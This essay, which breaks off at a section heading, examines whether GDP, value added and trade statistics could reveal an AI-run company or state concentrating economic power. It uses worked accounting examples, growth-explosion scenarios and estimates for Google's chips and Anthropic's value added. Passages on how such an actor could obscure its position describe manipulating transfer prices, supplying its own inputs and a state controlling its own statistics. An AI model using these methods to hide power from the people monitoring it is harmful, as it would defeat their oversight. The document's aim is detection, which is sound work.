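# Can Standard Economic Statistics Detect an AI Actor Concentrating Economic Power?

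## What do GDP, value added and trade data record?

Governments follow their economies mainly through national accounts, which add up what a country produces, spends and earns, and trade statistics, which record what it buys from and sells to other countries. Would these figures show an AI actor gathering economic power? An AI actor here is a company, state or other organisation whose AI systems do most of its production. Economic power means command over machines, energy, computing and skilled work, whether or not the actor sells what they produce. To be useful, a statistic would have to change when power shifted, change early enough for governments to respond, show which actor had gained the power, and be hard to falsify.

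Countries measure GDP, value added and trade using a shared set of accounting rules, the System of National Accounts (SNA). According to the United Nations' *The System of National Accounts (SNA)*, these rules are recommendations, with consistent concepts and classifications, for countries at every stage of development.

### One small economy, counted three ways

A producer's gross output is the full value of what it makes. Its value added is its gross output minus the value of the goods and services it bought and used up in production. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the sum of value added across all producers in a country, plus taxes on products and minus subsidies on products. The example below leaves out these taxes and subsidies.

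Suppose a country has three companies and no government. In one year, a power company sells $30 million of electricity to a data-centre operator, and the operator sells $100 million of computing to an AI company. The AI company sells $180 million of subscriptions, $120 million to households at home and $60 million to customers abroad. The operator also imports $40 million of servers.

| $ million | Gross output | Purchased inputs | Value added | Wages | Profit |
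|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power company | 30 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Data-centre operator | 100 | 30 | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| AI company | 180 | 100 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Total | 310 | 130 | 180 | 80 | 100 |

Gross output is $310 million, but that total counts the electricity three times, because the price of the computing includes the cost of the electricity and the price of the subscriptions includes the cost of both. The production approach to GDP instead sums value added, which excludes these repeats and comes to $180 million.

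The income route adds the $80 million in wages and $100 million in profit that production generates, which again gives $180 million. Profit here is counted before any charge for wear on equipment, which is what "gross" means in GDP.

The spending route adds up what final users buy, namely consumption (C), investment (I), government purchases (G) and exports (X), and then subtracts imports (M):

GDP = C + I + G + X − M = 120 + 40 + 0 + 60 − 40 = 180

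The servers count as investment, not as part of the operator's purchased inputs, because they last for years. The minus sign in front of imports cancels an entry made elsewhere in the formula, and doesn't mean that buying from abroad shrinks the economy, as people often assume. The $40 million of servers is already included in I, but the servers were made abroad, so statisticians subtract that amount, and the purchase has no effect on GDP.

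For AI this correction is large. Three Bank of Italy economists, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, worked through the American figures for the first three quarters of 2025. In the first quarter, technology investment on its face added more than a percentage point to annualised growth. Once they took out technology imports, the contribution was almost 0.3 points, followed by 0.6 and 0.2 points in the next two quarters. (They call imports a "drag" on GDP, a common shorthand but a misleading one.)

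The same economists also tried the production route, adding up growth in the value added of technology-heavy industries. These industries contributed about 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter and 0.7 in the second, or some 40% of growth in the first half of the year. Investment net of imports had accounted for around 20% of growth over nine months. Both routes must give the same total for the whole economy, but their figures for one part of it can differ. Investment net of imports leaves out what existing data centres and software companies sell, while the industry totals include plenty of business unrelated to AI. Estimates of "AI's contribution to GDP" can therefore vary a good deal depending on the route used.

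The $100 million of computing is not counted separately on the spending route, because the AI company used it up in making something else. Carpinelli and colleagues likewise sort sales of computing and AI services by whether they go to final users or serve as inputs for other businesses. A household's chatbot subscription is consumption and counts directly in GDP. So does computing that a lab rents to train a model, provided the lab books it as research and development, which the accounts treat as investment. A carmaker that runs AI on its production line is buying an input. The purchase adds to the AI company's value added and reduces the carmaker's, so GDP rises only if the carmaker then makes more or saves on something else it buys. The economists knew of no data on how computing divides between final users and other businesses. They assumed that a large share goes to final users, because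 other industries had only begun to adopt AI. That assumption was reasonable for 2025 but becomes less so as adoption spreads.

Real data never match as neatly as invented data. In the UK, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) compares the three estimates every year and balances them product by product. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) keeps its estimates of GDP and gross domestic income separate, and its *Updated Summary of NIPA Methodologies* (2023) describes the sources for each. Cross-checking is a modest safeguard against false reporting. If the data-centre operator hid half its sales, the rest would not match the AI company's record of its purchases. But a transfer inside a single company has no second party whose records could be used to check it.

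### Whose output is it?

Statisticians credit production to institutional units. *Chapter 5 (2025 SNA) / Chapter 4 (BPM7)*, the United Nations' draft text for the 2025 edition of the SNA, lists four attributes of such a unit. It can own assets in its own right, makes economic decisions for which it is legally responsible, can take on debts and sign contracts, and either has a complete set of accounts or could sensibly have one. Households, companies, non-profits and government bodies all qualify.

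Under the general definition in the System of National Accounts (SNA), an AI system is not an institutional unit, because it owns nothing and owes nothing, and no court holds it to account. Whatever it produces is therefore recorded as the output of the company or agency that runs it. Even if an AI system made every decision in a company, the company would still be the unit, because in the SNA a legal entity exists independently of whoever owns or controls it. The company's entry would look like any other company's.

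Each unit is made up of one or more establishments. An establishment is a business, or part of one, at a single location with a single main activity. The national accounts group similar establishments into industries. A company that owned a power plant, a chip factory and a data centre would therefore contribute to the value added of three industries, and the published tables would not show the company's total.

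An enterprise group, the level above the unit, is a set of companies under one owner's control. Business accountants routinely combine a group's members worldwide into one set of accounts, but national accountants do not combine them across borders. According to the United Nations chapter, each member is resident in the economy where it is located, and its output is not counted in the head office's country. Residence depends on where a unit has its "centre of predominant economic interest", which in practice usually means a place where it operates, or intends to, for a year or more. On that basis, a foreign company's data centre counts as a local unit even if the company never set up a local subsidiary.

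For companies with hardly any physical presence, such as many special purpose vehicles, residence is the place of incorporation. Changing that is a matter of paperwork, whereas moving a data centre is expensive, so figures that depend on the place of incorporation are much easier to shift.

Residence also explains the difference between GDP and gross national income (GNI). GDP follows the place where production happens, and GNI follows the people and companies who receive the income:

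GNI = GDP + income received from abroad − income paid abroad

Suppose a foreign company owns the data-centre operator in the example. GDP is still $180 million, but the operator's $50 million profit belongs to the foreign owner. Leaving aside tax and wear on the equipment, GNI is $130 million, and the other $50 million counts towards the GNI of the owner's country. GDP can therefore grow quickly in a country that hosts many data centres while most of the extra income goes to foreign owners.

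The large Western cloud companies all have their headquarters in the United States and build data centres around the world. Carpinelli and colleagues cite estimates that roughly half of global capacity is in the United States. Production at an American company's site abroad counts towards the host country's GDP, while the profit counts, at least in principle, towards American gross national income (GNI). GNI is therefore a better guide than GDP to who controls what. But because it is a national total, it can show that more income is going to American owners, but not that most of it is going to one of them.

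### Money values and quantities

All the figures so far are at current prices, in the money of the year. They can rise because a country makes more or because it charges more. To separate the two, statisticians divide by a deflator, a price index that equals 1 in some base year:

volume = value at current prices ÷ price index

Suppose that next year the AI company again sells $180 million of subscriptions, but each dollar buys twice as much work. Sales at current prices are unchanged. If statisticians lower the price index from 1 to 0.5 to reflect the improvement, measured volume doubles to $180 million ÷ 0.5 = $360 million. If they miss the improvement and leave the index at 1, measured volume stays at $180 million and the official record shows no growth.

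Deflators could easily miss improvements in AI systems. In *Making AI Count*, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) point out that these systems often improve a great deal with no corresponding change in price, while traditional deflators tend to assume that a product stays the same. Statistical offices can account for quality change by following an identical model from one period to the next, or by estimating how much buyers pay for each feature of a product. These methods work best for things like cars, whose features are visible and fairly stable. Coyle and Poquiz found virtually no work within official statistics on improvements in the quality of services.

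An industry's share of GDP, a popular measure, is normally a ratio of two current-price figures, so even a perfect deflator would not change it. A producer that doubles its quantities while halving its prices keeps the same share.

### Crossing a border and changing hands

Customs offices record goods when they cross a border. The balance of payments, the account of all transactions between a country's residents and non-residents, records goods when ownership passes between a resident and a non-resident, wherever the goods are. Exports and imports in GDP also follow the ownership rule. The ONS publishes the UK balance of payments as the Pink Book, on the same day as the national accounts. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) maintains the international manual of rules for compiling it, and the seventh edition, BPM7, came out together with the new SNA.

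The two methods can record the same shipment very differently. Suppose an American company sends $100 million of its own unpackaged chips to Malaysia, pays a contractor there $30 million to package them, and brings them home worth $130 million. Customs data show an export of $100 million and an import of $130 million. The chips never changed owner, so the balance of payments records only a $30 million import of services. Both methods show a trade deficit of $30 million, but total trade is $230 million in the customs data and $30 million in the balance of payments.

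A country's balance of payments can also include sales that its customs data omit. For example, a company such as a factoryless producer (a firm that designs and sells goods but pays others to manufacture them) may buy chips in Taiwan and sell them in Mexico without the chips ever entering its home country, so the customs office there has nothing to record.

Services do not pass through customs, so when a foreign firm rents computing in an American data centre, the deal can appear in the balance of payments but not in customs data. The balance of payments records it under a broad category. Carpinelli and colleagues report that American exports of computer services reached an annual rate of $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025, up 11% on a year earlier, but that figure combines AI with ordinary cloud hosting and much else.

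Under the rules on units, two subsidiaries of one group in different countries count as separate owners, so trade data record the goods and services that pass between them as exports and imports. The price on the invoice is initially a transfer price, which the group sets itself.

### From a new rule to a published figure

The rulebook is revised infrequently. *2025 SNA* (Singh, 2024) lists earlier versions from 1953, 1968, 1993 and 2008. The newest, the United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025*, keeps the basic framework of 2008 and adds treatments for newer features of the economy, including globalisation and digital technology. Two of the changes bear directly on AI. AI becomes a distinct type of software, as Coyle and Poquiz note, and data become an asset, valued mainly at production cost. Much of the rest is clarification, and in a background note on the recommendations, the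 United Nations counted only a handful that affect GDP.

The UN Statistical Commission, the body of national statisticians that approves the SNA, endorsed the programme of work for the revision in 2021. By November 2022 experts had sent out 58 guidance notes for consultation and received over 1,750 responses from 176 countries and territories, according to the Commission's *Report of the Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts* (2022). Drafting started in 2023, and the Commission approved the text in March 2025. That June, the UN Economic and Social Council's *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025) recommended that member states "consider" it as the international standard. The system has few, if any, stronger ways to make countries adopt it. A year after approval, the Commission's *Report on the fifty-seventh session* (2026) commended progress in editing the English text.

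Countries then have to put the rules into practice. Harper and Bese Goksu (2025), in *Strategy for Implementing 2025 SNA and BPM7*, give 2029–2030 as the target and say European Union countries are likely to start publishing on the new basis in 2029. They add that some countries have not yet adopted the 2008 version. United Nations minutes describe the dates as "only guidelines". The IMF's *SNA/BPM Implementation Planning Playbook* (2026) says countries cannot adopt all the recommendations at once and advises them to choose by user need and feasibility. A statistical office with other priorities may still have no separate figure for AI software in 2030.

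A country that meets the target will publish its first figures on the new basis eight or nine years after the revision began. Some national offices act sooner. BEA (2025) announced new data on business investment in data centres for its September 2025 annual update, years ahead of the international timetable. Annual updates also revise old figures as fuller tax, survey and budget data come in. The update that BEA (2026) scheduled for 30 September 2026 covered most of its statistics from the first quarter of 2021 onwards, so an estimate of American output in early 2021 could still change more than five years later.

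## How could an AI actor come to hold much of an economy's productive capacity?

Delays in economic statistics do little harm while an economy takes decades to double. Tom Davidson of Forethought, an Oxford research institute that studies the impact of AI, has considered what might happen if the doubling time fell to years or even weeks. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), he asks whether the leader in AI could end up producing almost everything without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. He calls the essay speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative. Most of it concerns countries, but a short appendix extends the argument to a single company.

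### A lead that widens

When two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one today, it will still be eight times the size in a century.

Davidson expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can automate both mental and physical work, to break this pattern. A country can already invest its output in more machines, and with AGI and robots it could also manufacture the workers to run them. More output would pay for more labour, which would produce more output, and the growth rate would keep rising. As a rough precedent, Davidson (2021) noted in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that world growth sped up greatly over the past 10,000 years, when labour, capital and technology could all accumulate together. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a formal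 model in which output becomes unlimited within a finite time if capital can accumulate, but growth eventually stops if it can't.

Davidson illustrates the accelerating path with a formula:

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is starting output, t is the number of years and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so bigger economies grow faster. Suppose one country starts at 60 and another at 40, and k is 0.001, which gives them initial growth rates of 6% and 4%. After 15 years the first produces 600 and the second 100. The first country's share of their combined output has risen from 60% to 86%, and a year later it is 93%.

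Soon afterwards the formula gives infinite output, which is impossible, but the argument depends only on growth becoming very fast for a while. Davidson also measures the lead in years. At 3% growth, a country whose economy is 50% larger than a rival's is about 14 years ahead, and it stays 14 years ahead if both follow the same accelerating path. Once output doubles every two years, it doubles seven times in 14 years, so the leader produces 128 times as much as its rival.

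### Trade and imitation

Countries that trade with each other grow more as one large economy would. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so if it stopped trading with other countries, the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A leader, or a bloc of allies, therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

Davidson thinks the United States could come to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 72% of the total. The analogy is loose, since Britain took four centuries and never came near half. A bloc has less far to go, because by his count the United States and its allies already produce just over half.

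No country makes everything it needs. Chip production, for example, depends on essential steps in many countries. But Davidson argues that even if a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. If output were doubling every year or faster, the country would soon make up the loss.

Davidson finds imitation much harder to dismiss. The leader has to invent new technologies, while followers can take apart its robots, train their own models on the output of its models, or learn from its public announcements. American AI companies would also have strong commercial reasons to sell abroad, because most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI directing workers in a German factory, which then builds new robots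 that count towards German GDP, not American.

He tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology spreading. He thinks this effort would most likely be an American-led alliance extending today's export controls on AI chips.

### One company in nine months

Imitation might be less of a problem for a company, which can more easily refuse deals that help its rivals. In the Forethought scenario, one company first gains a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps by automating its own research and then buying up most of the world's computing power. It then controls nearly all of the world's mental labour, adjusted for quality, but it still needs to acquire factories, machines and power plants before a rival catches up.

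Davidson puts the rest of the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, or four times annual world output. A company spending $1 trillion a year could never buy its way past that. It would need capital that builds more capital. Suppose it acquires $1 trillion of such capital, and the stock doubles every month for nine months:

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

The starting sum matters much less than the doubling time. A company that began with $500 billion would need just one more month. But if capital doubled once a year, a company with the larger starting sum would take almost nine years to pass $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything in the meantime.

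Davidson expected a doubling time of roughly one year just after AGI, so he considered the company's success plausible but unlikely. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, arrived at a similar figure in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which show what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to calculate how fast the economy could expand by reinvesting its output if robots did all the work. In this scenario, physical production doubled about once a year, or every 20 months if people consumed half of it. Binder thinks better production methods would speed this up. But today's economy has few autonomous robots and not enough machine tools to build them quickly, so he expects its first overall doubling to take several years.

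Estimates that the number of robots could double within months tend to be based on financial returns. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour employee could pay for itself in six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise uses the return on investment in robots to argue that their effective number could double within months, and faster still with outside capital. These returns would fall as more robots competed for work. Building the factories to make more robots could also take much longer than earning the money to buy them.

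Davidson has since become less sceptical. In a note added to the essay, he says the calculation should start just after a "software intelligence explosion" rather than at AGI. In such an explosion, AI systems improve AI algorithms and so become better at improving them further. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* says this loop requires that doubling research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms when the number of chips is held constant. Estimates from past research suggest a good chance that it would. A company with much better AI might then design machines that copy themselves faster, and Davidson now thinks it more plausible that the company would succeed.

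### Reasons to expect less

A more traditional view in economics is that early leads fade, because rivals copy the technology and invest until they catch up. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, modelled when this would hold for AGI. The model has a leader and a follower, each a country or bloc. In a simplified notation, T is the gap between them in the quality of their AI and U is the gap in how widely they use it:

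yearly change in T = aT + bU

yearly change in U = cT + dU

If a is negative, imitation shrinks the technology gap, and at −0.14 the gap would halve in about five years. The constant b reflects how much a country's AI improves through use, and c reflects how much better AI leads to wider use. Even if a and d are both negative, so that imitation would close either gap on its own, the feedback between the gaps keeps the lead growing if bc is greater than ad. For example, if a and d are both −0.2, the lead keeps growing if b and c each exceed 0.2.

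Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with extra terms for hardware and capital. The lead faded in about 20% of them. Between 39% and 62% reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. These shares depend on the range of values Sytsma chose for *a*, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which meant that in about five out of eight runs a technology lead grew by itself, before any other feedback. Those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether AI progress feeds on itself, which is an input to the model.

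Most economists expect little acceleration in economic growth. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, along with AI specialists and forecasters, between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast was for American GDP to grow by 2.5% a year. The economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, and even then predicted growth of only 3.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that they cited the decades electricity and personal computers took to raise productivity, the years needed to build power plants and data centres, and the ageing population. An earlier review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), considered nine objections to very rapid growth and concluded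 that most were unlikely to be decisive, but that high confidence in such growth was also unwarranted.

Slow national growth would not rule out concentration, because one actor could gain capacity at the expense of others. The economists were also forecasting GDP as statisticians record it. Some respondents who expected unusually fast growth thought American GDP might stop being a relevant indicator in a radically changed world.

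### Half of what?

The Forethought essay sets its threshold for outgrowing the world as a share of GDP, which assumes that GDP would measure the leader's output correctly. The company calculation compares capital instead, but has a similar weakness. Davidson's $400 trillion is a multiple of world GDP, and nobody would have paid a market price for most of the company's $512 trillion of self-built machines. If machines became hundreds of times more plentiful, they would also become much cheaper, so the calculation only holds at the first month's prices. Binder does not convert physical output into GDP, because an industrial explosion would upend the prices needed to do so. An actor could account for more than half of the world's machines and energy long before it accounted for half of world GDP, if it ever did.

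### Four stages towards self-sufficiency

An AI actor would probably move away from ordinary trade by degrees.

| Stage | What the AI actor does | What it exchanges with outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Selling AI services | Sells subscriptions and automated work | Sells most of its output; buys computing, electricity and skilled work |
| Making its own inputs | Runs its own data centres and power plants, and uses its own AI in place of contractors | Still sells services; buys equipment and materials |
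| Building its own capital | Uses its machines to build more machines, factories and power plants | Sells enough to pay for materials, land and parts it cannot make |
| Trading little with outsiders | Puts nearly all its output into its own expansion | Buys a few scarce materials and sells very little |

The AI company in the earlier three-company example sells AI services. If it took over its data-centre operator and power supplier, it would be making its own inputs. Real companies could be in two stages at once, or stop at any stage. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) models robots that build robots, and in one outcome the robot population sustains itself but levels off.

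How an actor pays for its expansion also affects how many records it leaves. Outside investors would want accounts, and their payments would be recorded. An actor that used its own machines and energy to build more would leave fewer records. Binder calculates that an automated industrial sector would need neither human labour nor supplies from the rest of the economy. That calculation covers a whole sector, including mines and chip factories, and a single company would find it much harder to replace all its suppliers.

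### Four tests for a statistic

The first test is whether the statistic changes by more than its usual revisions and business-cycle swings as the actor gains economic power. A figure that would rise just as much in an ordinary investment boom is weak evidence.

A statistic also has to change early enough for governments to act, and how much delay is acceptable depends on how fast the actor grows. If a statistical office publishes a quarterly average one month after the quarter ends, the figure is in effect two and a half months old. An actor that doubled every year would have grown by about 16% in that time, while one that doubled every month would be almost six times as large. Governments need time to respond as well. Sytsma tested what happened when a follower began to restrict the leader only once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest restrictions prevented 93% of the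 hundredfold gaps that would otherwise have followed when AI progress did not speed up further progress, and about 12% when it did.

A useful statistic must also identify the right actor. Governments could infer from a surge in world chip production that someone was building a lot of computing capacity, but not who controlled it. To use the national accounts for this, investigators would first have to link each legal unit to its ultimate owner.

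The last test is how much money or capacity the actor would lose by falsifying the figure. A corporate group can change a transfer price at almost no cost. To hide a large data centre's electricity use, it might have to build a separate power supply or get a utility to lie. Fines add to the cost only if someone is likely to discover the deception. If the AI actor is a state, it may also run the statistical office, and could then cheaply falsify any figure that only that office collects.

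## What changes in the figures when a firm makes what it used to buy?

When an AI actor starts making its own inputs, statisticians have fewer sales to count. Some official figures then fall, others rise, and total GDP may not change.

### A merger in numbers

In a simplified version of the earlier three-company economy, a power company sells electricity to a data-centre operator for $10, the operator sells computing to an AI company for $40, and the AI company sells a service to households for $100. Nobody buys anything else, so the companies' value added is $10, $30 and $60 respectively. The AI company then buys the operator, and later the power company. The machines, the staff and the $100 price stay the same.

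| $ | Three separate companies | AI company owns the data centre | AI company owns both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross output, whole economy | 150 | 110 | 100 |
| Value added, whole economy | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| AI company's revenue | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| AI company's purchased inputs | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| AI company's value added | 60 | 90 | 100 |

Total value added stays at $100 because every price except the last appears twice in the sum, once as a sale and once as a purchase:

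10 + (40 − 10) + (100 − 40) = 100

The $10 and the $40 cancel out in total value added, so the total stays the same if they change or disappear. Gross output, however, drops by $50 when the companies stop selling to each other, so using it to measure the economy would wrongly show a contraction of a third. Ranking companies by revenue would make the AI company look no bigger than before, even though its own value added rises as it takes over the chain.

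Statistical offices rarely publish that figure, because they keep individual companies' returns confidential.

The table also assumes that the three businesses become one unit. If the AI company keeps the other two as subsidiaries that invoice each other, statisticians still count three units and gross output stays at $150. Raising the transfer price of computing from $40 to $70 changes the three value-added figures to $10, $60 and $30. If all three units are in one country, their total value added is still $100, but an investigator has to add up the subsidiaries to see that one owner has all of it.

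The result also depends on outsiders buying the final product at a market price. If the merged company cut its price to $80, its value added would fall to $80, although it would control the same machines. If it instead sold half of the service at the original price and used the other half itself, its sales would be only $50, and statisticians would have to value the rest some other way.

An AI actor could also build its own power plant and data centre instead of buying existing ones. Its value added would rise to $100 as before, but its former suppliers would still have their equipment. If they found new customers, GDP would grow. If they didn't, GDP would eventually settle back at $100, with a lot of machinery idle. In the meantime, the construction would count as investment, as in any building boom.

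### What a merger removes from the record

The merged company doesn't need to price its electricity or computing. Statisticians lose two prices they might have used in a deflator, and a competition authority can no longer compare the $40 with what other operators charge. If the biggest users of computing all made their own, the remaining market prices would be those paid by smaller customers and might be a poor guide to costs in the rest of the industry.

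The split between industries becomes less reliable too. Before the merger, $10 of value added belonged to electricity, $30 to data hosting and $60 to software. If the merged company files a single return, all $100 may be counted under its main activity. Surveys of individual establishments can separate the three, but the company then has to report what its electricity was worth, and it can choose a value that suits it.

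Statisticians can no longer cross-check the two sales either, and in countries with a value-added tax, the tax authority loses two invoices.

The ratio of a company's value added to its sales does change, rising from 60% for the AI company before the mergers to 100% afterwards. Economists have long used this ratio as a rough gauge of how much of a production chain a company owns, but it also rises when a company becomes more profitable. If the AI company had stayed independent of its suppliers and raised its price from $100 to $160, its value added would be $120 and its ratio 75%. A high ratio is therefore only a reason to look at a company's accounts more closely.

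### Owning a supplier without using it

In the example, the merged company uses all the electricity and computing it makes, but real companies often own a supplier and get little or nothing from it. In *Vertical Integration and Input Flows* (2014), Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson studied American companies in goods-producing industries that owned plants at successive stages of production. About half of the upstream plants reported no shipments to their own company's downstream plants.

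The three economists think such companies mainly share intangible inputs, like management know-how. Their evidence is that newly bought plants came to resemble the buyer's other plants in several ways. Ramondo, Rappoport and Ruhl (2016), in *Intrafirm Trade and Vertical Fragmentation in U.S. Multinational Corporations*, likewise found that the median foreign affiliate of an American multinational shipped nothing to the rest of the group. A few large affiliates in large groups accounted for most of the trade inside companies.

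If the AI company bought the power company but left it selling to its old customers, gross output would not fall. The mergers that matter might therefore reduce gross output less than the example suggests. A firm also seldom invoices its own units for know-how. An AI company that bought a factory could install its own software there at almost no cost, and the accounts might show only a rise in the factory's profits.

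Both studies cover physical goods, though, and companies that had no particular need to supply themselves. An AI company short of computing would probably buy a data centre for its own use, so its internal deliveries would resemble those of the few large affiliates more than those of the median one.

### Google's chips

Google has moved towards making its own inputs by designing its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), while most of its rivals rely on chips from Nvidia. The research group Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world total. TPUs provide almost 4 million of them, with a plausible range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million.

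Contract factories make these chips, and the American chip company Broadcom helps Google design them and supplies the finished product. Google also needs the same expensive high-bandwidth memory as everyone else. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts this memory at 63% of the component costs of AI chips. The main cost Google avoids by designing its own chips is Nvidia's profit margin.

Google does not publish the cost of a TPU, so any comparison with Nvidia rests on assumptions. At an assumed $20,000 per H100-equivalent, a round figure for the chip alone, four million H100-equivalents of Nvidia capacity would cost $80 billion. Nvidia's production costs are only about a quarter to a third of its sales, but Google pays Broadcom's margin, and its costs per unit of speed may differ from Nvidia's.

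| Google's cost as a share of the Nvidia price | Cost of 4 million H100-equivalents | Saving against Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | $28 billion | $52 billion |
| 50% | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| 75% | $60 billion | $20 billion |

The middle row is a guess at a typical case. At that cost, Epoch AI's range for the number of TPUs gives a saving of between $31 billion and $45 billion. The conversion between chips is also uncertain. Epoch AI bases it on maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic and warns that chips also differ in memory and software, so chips with the same rating may not be equally useful for a particular job.

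Investment statistics use the lower figure, because national accountants value equipment at what the buyer paid, which for a TPU is the bill from Broadcom and other suppliers. They count Google's own design work separately, as research and development valued at cost. In practice, American statisticians estimate much of equipment investment from factory shipments and imports rather than buyers' books, so they may start from the value on a customs form. None of these methods uses the price of equivalent Nvidia chips. On the middle assumption, $40 billion of recorded investment gives Google capacity that would cost an Nvidia customer $80 billion.

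This is a serious exception to the merger result, because chips count as investment. Suppose a chip designer pays $15 to a factory abroad and $5 in wages, then sells the chip to an AI company for $50. Investment is $50 and imports are $15, so the chip adds $35 to GDP. If the AI company instead hires the designers and orders the same chip from the same factory, investment is the $20 cost, imports are still $15, and the chip adds $5. GDP is lower by the designer's $30 profit, even though the chip and its use are the same.

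The AI company charges less depreciation on a $20 chip than on a $50 one, so its profits after depreciation are $30 higher over the chip's life. This gain doesn't appear in GDP, because GDP is measured before depreciation and the company's gross value added from selling its service is the same either way. GDP can therefore fall in the same year that an actor strengthens its position by starting to make its own machines.

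Google's TPU chips do have an outside price when they go to other companies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy more than one gigawatt of TPU systems for the AI company Anthropic. Epoch AI's overview of AI finances puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, so the chips do not seem to have been cheap. The price isn't quite arm's-length, because Broadcom agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google is one of Anthropic's investors. Still, statisticians could record the same model of chip at a much higher value in a data centre built for Anthropic than in Google's own data centres.

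Outsiders also have to guess how Google divides its computing internally. Google uses some for its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and some for search and other products, and it rents out the rest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates DeepMind's share at about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI, which rents most of its computing, was easier to estimate because it had chosen to disclose the total power capacity of its data centres, though nothing in the national accounts required it to. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* converts that capacity to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

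### Anthropic's value added

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, rents almost all its computing. In late 2026 it published its accounts to sell shares to the public, and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) updated them to the end of September. The accounts allow an estimate of its value added for the third quarter.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports Anthropic's revenue as $16.956 billion, based on the filing's unaudited interim figures. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile for investors, puts its compute and infrastructure expense at $9.863 billion. The difference, about $7.1 billion, overstates Anthropic's value added because the company also buys other goods and services.

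We can estimate how much Anthropic buys by starting with its total operating expenses and subtracting what was not spent on inputs. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts total operating expenses at $17.5 billion. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) gives the $1.7 billion cost of employees, which we subtract because wages are part of value added. *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports $1.96 billion in non-cash charitable contributions, mostly from a scheme that matches employees' donations. We subtract these too, because a gift is not an input to production. After compute, pay and donations, $4.0 billion of expenses remains.

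| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | −9.9 |
| Other purchases (the remainder) | −4.0 |
| **Value added** | **3.1** |
| Employees' pay | 1.7 |
| Profit before donations | 1.4 |

Value added is about $3.1 billion, or 18% of revenue. The last two rows give the same total from the income side, but they are not an independent check because the $4.0 billion is a remainder.

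The estimate assumes that the whole $9.9 billion was paid to other companies for services used up in the quarter. Any depreciation on Anthropic's own equipment included in that figure, or in the remaining $4.0 billion, belongs in gross value added.

It also assumes that the $1.7 billion for employees includes the $1.07 billion of stock-based pay that EconoTimes reports. That seems likely, because Anthropic had only 5,300 employees at the end of September (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). If the $1.7 billion excluded stock, their cash and benefits alone would have averaged almost $1.3 million a year. In that case, value added would be about $4.2 billion.

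The estimate also leaves out in-house research, which could add several billion dollars, counted as investment. A reasonable range for the value Anthropic added to the services it sold is $3 billion to $7 billion, and the lower end is more likely.

One advantage of value added over revenue is that it doesn't depend on how a firm accounts for marketplace fees. Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue and treats the marketplace's cut as a marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, which appeared before the accounts were public. If a customer pays $100 and the marketplace keeps $20, Anthropic could report revenue of $100 or $80, depending on the accounting method. Its value added is the same either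 way, because the $20 is either subtracted as a purchase or never included.

### Renting makes a company look smaller

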